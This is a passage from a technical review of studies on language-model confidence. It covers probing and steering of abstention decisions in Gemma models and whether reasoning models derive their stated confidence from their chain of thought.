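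Statistically, such a repeated misjudgment looks the same as a separate readiness to commit. The experiment therefore shows that the extra content of stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, but it doesn't show whether that content is a bad estimate of correctness or a measure of something else. Kumaran's conclusion leaves some room for a bad estimate, since Kumaran still calls stated confidence a form of confidence and notes that a subjective estimate of being right need not match the truth.

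### The decision inside the network

If the rating and the decision depend on a common state, that state should exist before the model sees the request to commit or abstain. Kumaran looked for it in Gemma 4 at the post-answer position, where Kumaran and colleagues had found a stored confidence estimate in Gemma 3. Probes there predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two kinds of stated confidence combined with the answer probability predicted correctness equally well but the decision less well, at about 0.82, so the network contained some information about its coming decision that these three signals lacked.

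Most of this information appeared only once the answer was in place. At the end of the question, before the options, the probes reached 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. The directions that predicted the two outcomes were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.01. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

As with the error-detection probes, a probe should score high for the decision because the same network goes on to make it. Correctness also depends on facts the network may not have. In the example of the perfectly calibrated model, a probe that read the model's estimate exactly would score 1.00 for the decision and 0.76 for correctness.

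Kumaran then used steering to test whether the state affects the decision. He took the direction from answers with low stated confidence to answers with high stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for answer probability. Steering toward low confidence at the end of the final prompt made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence reduced abstention by less, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

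This is evidence that something specific to stated confidence can affect whether a model commits to an answer. It doesn't show that giving a high rating causes the model to commit, nor does Kumaran claim that. The direction specific to answer probability also changed abstention, so both affect the decision. The test covered only one model because the two original directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate cleanly.

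### Earlier evidence that confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had already linked internal confidence to abstention. Models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options, then saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o got 64% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 57% of questions and got 69% of the others right. Its answer probability in the first round predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did.

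The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on about 28% of questions without steering. At the strongest settings, steering toward low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59% at the low-confidence extreme to 54% at the high-confidence extreme, because Gemma was now answering questions it would otherwise have skipped.

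The steering direction came from contrasting cases where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where it preferred the answer only slightly. The direction may have contained part of the decision whether to abstain, as well as confidence in the answer. A similar problem affects the study's estimate that about two-thirds of the steering effect came from moving probability from abstaining to the answers. Gemma chose the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstaining is almost the same as abstaining less.

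In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. It abstained more as the threshold rose but did not follow the rule exactly. When its answer probability was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, rather than 80%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. Models can therefore use an internal confidence signal to follow such a rule, but whether they do depends on the wording.

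Stated confidence also improved predictions of abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability and question difficulty. However, it was worse than answer probability at identifying correct answers. The commit-or-abstain experiment follows up this result by testing what the additional signal represents.

### Judging and correcting answers

Stated confidence sometimes identifies correct answers almost as well as answer probability does. In the error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues, where Gemma 3 27B wrote its own answers to trivia questions instead of choosing from options, the AUROC was 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for answer probability.

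When Gemma later checked all its answers, answer probability predicted its verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. This resembles the commit-or-abstain result, but here Gemma was explicitly judging correctness, not deciding whether to send an answer to a user. This somewhat supports the idea that ratings and later decisions agree because both express the same fallible opinion about whether the answer is right.

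After each verdict, Gemma gave a second answer, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Among the wrong answers it changed, its stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.52). Low stated confidence was therefore a sign that Gemma might abandon an answer, but not that it had a better one. Probes at the post-answer position were somewhat better at predicting whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.61).

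### What stated confidence adds to answer probability

These results change how to read the earlier finding that Gemma's stated confidence contains much more than its answer probability. In the commit-or-abstain experiments, the additional content was mostly not evidence about whether the answer was right. When Kumaran combined all the signals to predict correctness, each form of stated confidence typically uniquely accounted for only about 2% of the explained variation. For abstention, the more informative of the two forms uniquely accounted for between 16% and 64%.

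A model that outputs "90%" could therefore be faithfully reporting a real internal state, even though that state is not a good estimate of its chance of being right. The number would be connected to something that affects the model's later behavior, so it would not be imitation in the simple sense. But a user who takes it as a probability of correctness will still be misled. Recalibrating the numbers would not solve this, because it would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged.

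The results also don't show whether the model has privileged access, because nobody tested whether an equally informed outsider could predict which answers it would withhold.

### Other explanations for the gap

The model's confidence ratings and its decisions to withhold answers may both reflect a tendency to sound assertive. A model that was equally assertive about everything would not produce a gap, because identical ratings can't predict which answers it will withhold. Its assertiveness would have to vary between questions, for instance by rising on topics that people usually write about with certainty. Controlling for difficulty would not remove this effect. The earlier abstention study also controlled for some features of the questions' meaning, but these captured only 23% of the variation in its numerical representation of the questions.

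The common factor might also be a persona that the model learned in post-training. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers and Gemma 4 withheld 15%, although their accuracy was fairly similar, at 64% and 58%. How readily a model abstains evidently depends on more than its accuracy. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward signals that control caution and style without tying those signals closely to correctness.

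A persona, like assertiveness, could explain the gap only if it made the model bolder about some questions than others. Researchers could test this by assigning the model a bold or cautious role while keeping its answers fixed. If the ratings and decisions changed together on the same questions, the readiness to commit might be part of the role. The user in these experiments also doesn't exist, and the model only writes "A" or "B", so the decision may be closer to a second self-assessment than to an action with real consequences.

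Using answer probability as the stand-in for evidence also matters. The model sees its completed answer both when it rates its confidence and when it decides whether to commit, but the answer probability comes from before the answer is written. This shared format could explain part of the agreement between ratings and decisions. P(True) would be a fairer comparison, because it is also a token probability but comes from a prompt that shows the answer. If P(True) had a similar gap, the gap would reflect how the model evaluates finished answers in general, not something specific to putting confidence into words.

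The questions may also have made stated confidence look worse than usual. In 76% to 84% of their SimpleQA errors, the models chose the wrong option closest in meaning to the right one. Such an answer can still look plausible when the model rereads it. Gemma's much better result on trivia questions without options suggests that the size of the gap may depend on how plausible the wrong answers are.

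## Whether reasoning models read their confidence off their own chain of thought

A reasoning model could state its confidence without access to its network's internal state. Before answering, it writes a chain of thought in which it proposes answers, raises doubts and checks its work. When someone asks how sure it is, it could summarize that text as a percentage.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace of the obscure engineer from the earlier example. It writes that Turin seems likely, brings up Porto, mentions a factory in Turin, adds that it can't rule out Lyon, and then states 50% confidence in Turin. Anyone who read this text could arrive at a similar figure.

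Such a figure could still reflect the model's own uncertainty. If the network gives substantial probability to several cities, sampling will tend to put more than one of them in the trace. The model can then estimate its confidence from the text alone, as an outside reader could. But a model may also write "wait, maybe it's Porto" because reasoning texts usually contain such remarks, and then its percentage would summarize imitated doubt.

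If the trace contains everything the model knows about its chances, its stated confidence should add nothing for an ideal reader:

Pr(correct | question, trace, stated confidence) = Pr(correct | question, trace).

Researchers can test whether a reasoning model bases its stated confidence on its chain of thought by giving the chain of thought to another model, editing it, swapping in another model's, or asking for confidence before any reasoning. They have tried all of these except the swap, though mostly in separate studies with different models.

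### A separate reader of the trace

The most direct test used semantic entropy as its standard of reliability. This measure, which rises as a model's sampled answers spread over more meanings, is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. If every answer is Turin, H is 0. If 80% are Turin and 20% are Porto, it is 0.50, and an even split among four cities gives 1.39.

In 2025, researchers gave DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, 270 questions from five datasets, some requiring reasoning and others only recall of a fact. When the model had to answer without a chain of thought, its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Its stated confidence became more reliable as the researchers gave it larger reasoning budgets, until it was nearly as reliable as semantic entropy. This happened even on the simple factual questions, which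 need little reasoning.

The researchers then gave the traces to a separate reader model, which estimated confidence from the text alone. Its estimates were as reliable as DeepSeek's own. The researchers interpret the final percentage as largely a summary of the different possibilities that came up during reasoning. On this view, a single long trace explores the answers the model might give, as semantic entropy does across many responses.

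This is good evidence that a reader can recover most of the useful information in the percentage, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek arrived at its number in the same way. Two estimates can be equally reliable overall but wrong about different answers, so that combining them works better than using either alone. A stricter test would be whether DeepSeek's stated confidence improves predictions that already use the reader's estimate. A reader may also make up for missing private information by knowing more about the subject.

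In a related test, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Reasoning about Uncertainty*) showed each model its original trace and answer in a new conversation and asked for a new confidence estimate. Asking the models to look for flaws improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

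Looking for flaws tends to lower a model's confidence, which can make an overconfident model better calibrated even if it doesn't find the actual mistakes. A fresh copy of the model, as in the agent experiment by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, is also a poor substitute for an outside observer, because the same network may recompute the same internal signals.

### Which parts of the trace affect confidence

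*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that reason at length with counterparts that don't, using six datasets. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart (57% compared with 64%), but its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.64).

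Qwen3 can answer with or without extended reasoning, which should allow a cleaner comparison because the network is the same. The paper reports much better confidence with reasoning, but its main results for Qwen3 in reasoning mode are identical in every column to those for another model, QwQ, which suggests a copying error.

The researchers also stopped the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. In the reasoning models, confidence generally became more accurate as the reasoning went on, although the accuracy of the answers changed little. In one case, the model answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose after the reasoning included the fact that Cleisthenes had created the Council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when the model rejected him.

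To find out which parts of the trace mattered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove either hedging phrases such as "maybe" or the passages where the model explored alternatives and changed course. They then gave the edited trace back to the model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. In a third version of the trace, they kept the reasoning about the question but cut the model's explicit assessment of its own confidence.

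| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

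Accuracy was nearly the same for all versions with some reasoning, so the edits mainly changed confidence. Removing the assessment of confidence made little difference, which suggests that the model relied more on its reasoning about the question than on that assessment.

Removing hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right. The hedges therefore helped the model match its stated confidence to its accuracy, but it could rank its answers without them.

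Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most. This is true for calibration, which was about as bad without the passages that explore alternatives as with no reasoning at all. But without those passages, the model still kept about half of the improvement in AUROC on TriviaQA and more than four-fifths of it on NonambigQA. The information behind this remaining improvement could have come from the supporting facts left in the trace or from inside the network.

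These edits show that the text affects the stated number, but not that the text alone determines it, because changing the text also changes the model's activations. The study didn't test whether a different model would respond to the edits in the same way.

### When longer reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers

Yoon and colleagues also added "Wait," to the end of finished reasoning traces to make the models continue, but this did not reliably improve calibration. The result is compatible with the DeepSeek experiment, which started from no reasoning, because more text may add little once a trace has brought up the main alternatives.

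Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

They then looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the model's average stated confidence. More reasoning raised it by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude, even though their answers were still wrong. People who have more time to think can also become more confident without changing their answers.

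*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of how reasoning could make a model overconfident. If a model settles on a hypothesis at the start and assumes it is right in every later step, supporting text accumulates in the trace. A model that judges its confidence by how consistent the trace is will then become more confident, but no more likely to be right, because that depends on the initial hypothesis. The proof assumes that the model never abandons this hypothesis, so it doesn't apply to reasoning that finds and corrects a mistake.

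Longer reasoning can also reduce overconfidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several correct solutions, where a model can be wrongly confident that it has listed them all. Models that reasoned briefly stayed confident as the tasks became harder and they missed more solutions. Models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence, perhaps because finding another solution is a reason to suspect there are more.

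*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Across its datasets, reasoning raised one kind of confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer, for both right and wrong answers. Once the reasoning has arrived at "3 inches", the final answer is easy to predict from the preceding text, so its probability is high even if the correct length is 2 inches.

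To test this explanation, they masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning trace and recalculated the answer's probability. They then measured how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised the score with reasoning to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

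So after a model has reasoned, the probability it gives its answer mostly measures how well that answer agrees with its chain of thought. A model that reported this probability as its confidence would sound sure of nearly everything. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found a related pattern in reasoning models, whose stated confidence was more closely related to whether they later stood by an answer than to whether the answer was right.

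But stated confidence need not behave like answer probability. Welch and colleagues also used a measure similar to P(True), and reasoning did not systematically raise it. Prompting Qwen3-VL to reason raised the measure's ranking score from 0.47 to 0.56 on visual math problems but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.31 on pet breed identification. Agreement among repeated answers was more robust on tasks that called for reasoning, and its score on the math problems rose from 0.35 to 0.68.

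### Trace length and words of doubt

An outsider may be able to learn something from a reasoning trace without understanding it. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that the number of tokens in a trace predicted whether the answer was right nearly as well as the model's stated confidence did. Shorter traces were more likely to lead to right answers. Across four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, ten datasets and three prompts, the average AUROC for trace length was within about 0.03 of the average for stated confidence.

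Putting stated confidence and reasoning length on the same scale and adding them gave the highest AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations. This is evidence that stated confidence does not fully summarize the trace. If a model's stated confidence leaves out information carried by the length of its reasoning, an outsider could improve on that estimate without access to the network.

Trace length predicts correctness partly because harder problems tend to need longer solutions. To control for this, Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 math problems by difficulty ratings from GPT-4o. Both trace length and stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance within each level, although problems in the same level may still differ in difficulty.

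They also tested whether the signal in trace length was a side effect of training. A common form of reinforcement learning divides the penalty for a wrong response by its length, which can encourage longer wrong responses. The signal persisted without this division. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, training without it raised the AUROC of trace length from 0.56 to 0.59, while that of stated confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.57.

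Devic and colleagues argue that reasoning training creates this signal, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On a set of math problems, response length had an average AUROC of 0.87 in reasoning models and 0.88 in models without such training. On other benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since a model without reasoning training still writes out its work on a math problem but has little to write out on a trivia question.

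The length of a reasoning trace is only a rough guide to whether an individual answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.3 and 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups overlapped substantially in length.

Words of doubt are another visible signal. In one of Devic and colleagues' models, counting "maybe" predicted errors on trivia with an AUROC of 0.81, the same as trace length. The researchers chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results, so the word-count scores are somewhat optimistic, but "maybe" was the best on seven of the ten datasets. *SELFDOUBT* compares how often a trace expresses doubt with how often the model explicitly checks its work.

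A model can express more doubt in its reasoning without being more uncertain. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analyzed 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that reasoning training consistently made models acknowledge uncertainty more often. These acknowledgments were often unrelated to whether the answer was right, though in other cases they were a useful sign of a wrong answer. Some of the doubt in a trace may therefore be a style that models learn from reasoning examples. A confidence percentage that faithfully summarized this doubt would still be misleading.

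### Confidence before any reasoning

If a model's stated confidence depends entirely on its chain of thought, it should be uninformative before the chain of thought exists. DeepSeek's stated confidence was nearly uninformative without a chain of thought.

*CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning is a forecast, like P(IK), whereas confidence stated afterwards can judge a particular answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. It should state 60% confidence before each attempt, then high confidence after the six correct answers and low confidence after the other four.

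Comparisons usually find that models' confidence ratings improve somewhat after they answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after answering 1,800 questions in each of several subjects. The later ratings were better calibrated and more informative in nearly all settings, but usually only modestly. The largest improvements were in math, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that weren't apparent from the question.

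A model trained to forecast events gives the clearest evidence that reasoning can leave confidence almost unchanged. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models that read news articles, predict an outcome and state the probability that they are right. They gave the 32-billion-parameter version an empty reasoning section so that it would answer immediately, then compared those answers with its normal ones.

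The model's average confidence on each question was nearly the same in both conditions. The rank correlation was 0.90 on the main test set and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of questions from another source. Reasoning improved accuracy by only about two percentage points on the main set.

This model did not need a trace to produce its usual confidence, but that doesn't show it had privileged access to its own uncertainty. When it answered immediately, its confidence was similar overall, but only 67% of its answers matched the ones it gave most often after reasoning. This suggests that much of its confidence depended on the question rather than the particular answer. Sarfati and colleagues also observe that the model's stated confidence tracks how hard a question is, which an outsider could judge from the same articles. The averages also hide differences in confidence between responses to the same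 question, and those differences might still depend on the trace.

The contrast with DeepSeek may come from training. The forecasting model had learned to attach probabilities to its predictions, and its prompt explained a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. A general-purpose reasoning model may have no reliable way to produce a confidence number until it has written out some alternatives.

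### Probes on a forecasting model

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the eight-billion-parameter version's forecasts would be right. Each probe combined activations from across the prompt and reasoning instead of using a single position. The table compares their chosen probe with the model's stated confidence on the same 3,020 responses.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE |
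|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.093 |

The two signals were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, but the model's stated confidence was too high. When it stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The researchers describe overconfidence as more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge. Because the two signals ranked forecasts equally well, rescaling the stated numbers might have closed much of the gap without anyone looking inside the network.

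Probes that used only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the reasoning added little that the probe could use. This fits the finding that the larger model's confidence hardly changed with reasoning.

We would also expect this if the information came from the articles. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. An outsider wouldn't know which answer was correct, but could often see whether the articles contained a clear candidate.

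In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was better than stated confidence at both tasks. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence, and the advantage remained after the researchers excluded traces that had already stated a probability. The network or the trace therefore contained information that the stated confidence didn't reflect. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same text to another model and train it on the same graded forecasts, which Sarfati and colleagues didn't do.

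### Whether internal signals drive the written doubts

A reader of the chain of thought could match the model's confidence even if internal signals had produced the text. The words that Devic and colleagues found most informative, such as "maybe" and "wait", tend to appear where the network spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, so the response could have gone in a different direction at those points. This links the visible doubt to the state of the network, but uncertainty about the next word may have little to do with the final answer.

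Interventions provide stronger evidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* derived a confidence direction from models' own confidence ratings during reasoning, and found that intervening on it changed whether the models went back on an answer. The rating and the decision to reconsider therefore seem to share an internal cause. The connection is loose, though, since across models and datasets the ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with whether the model committed to an answer, and 0.22 within individual traces.

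Kumaran and colleagues' work on Magistral also fits this account, since a probe could predict the model's later confidence rating from its reasoning more accurately toward the end of that reasoning.

The forecasting study shows that the trace can leave out something that affects the stated number. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt and compared the new responses with the originals. In 460 cases, the stated probability changed by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would from one attempt to the next. In 79% of those 107 cases, a probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

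Some of these changes may be noise, because each probability was an average of only three responses and the researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its wording. If the effect is real, the model did not base its confidence on its chain of thought alone. But it could see which articles were in the prompt, so an outside reader given the whole prompt might have adjusted the probability in the same way.

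How a model reads its reasoning trace may also help indicate whether its answer is correct. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's attention on 200 math word problems. As the model wrote its final answer, its attention moved steadily forward through the trace and returned to key steps in 159 of 171 correct solutions, but in only 3 of 26 wrong ones. A person reading the text would not see this pattern. The study didn't ask the model for its confidence or check whether a different model would read the same trace in the same way.

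### Keeping or exchanging the trace

If the words of the trace fully determined stated confidence, the same trace should always receive the same rating. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested this by cutting off the last 64 tokens of a trace and asking the model how confident it was in its partial solution. On average, the same traces received higher ratings when the prompt contained additional context than in the standard setup. The rating therefore depended on more than the trace, although any reader could also see the additional context.

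Researchers do not seem to have exchanged reasoning traces between models and compared their stated confidence. Two equally capable models would answer the same questions, and each would then rate both sets of traces and answers without being told who wrote them. The important measure would be AUROC, which depends on how confidence ranks the answers rather than on its overall level, because models tend to be more confident in answers that appear to be their own. If each model identified its own mistakes better than the other model did from the same text, that would be evidence that its confidence draws on information beyond the trace.

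Questions about obscure facts would best test whether a model reads its confidence off its chain of thought. A model may write "I remember that she was born in Turin" both when it has retrieved the fact and when it is making something up, and a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell the two cases apart. If the model gives higher confidence when it has retrieved the fact, it is using information that isn't in its chain of thought.
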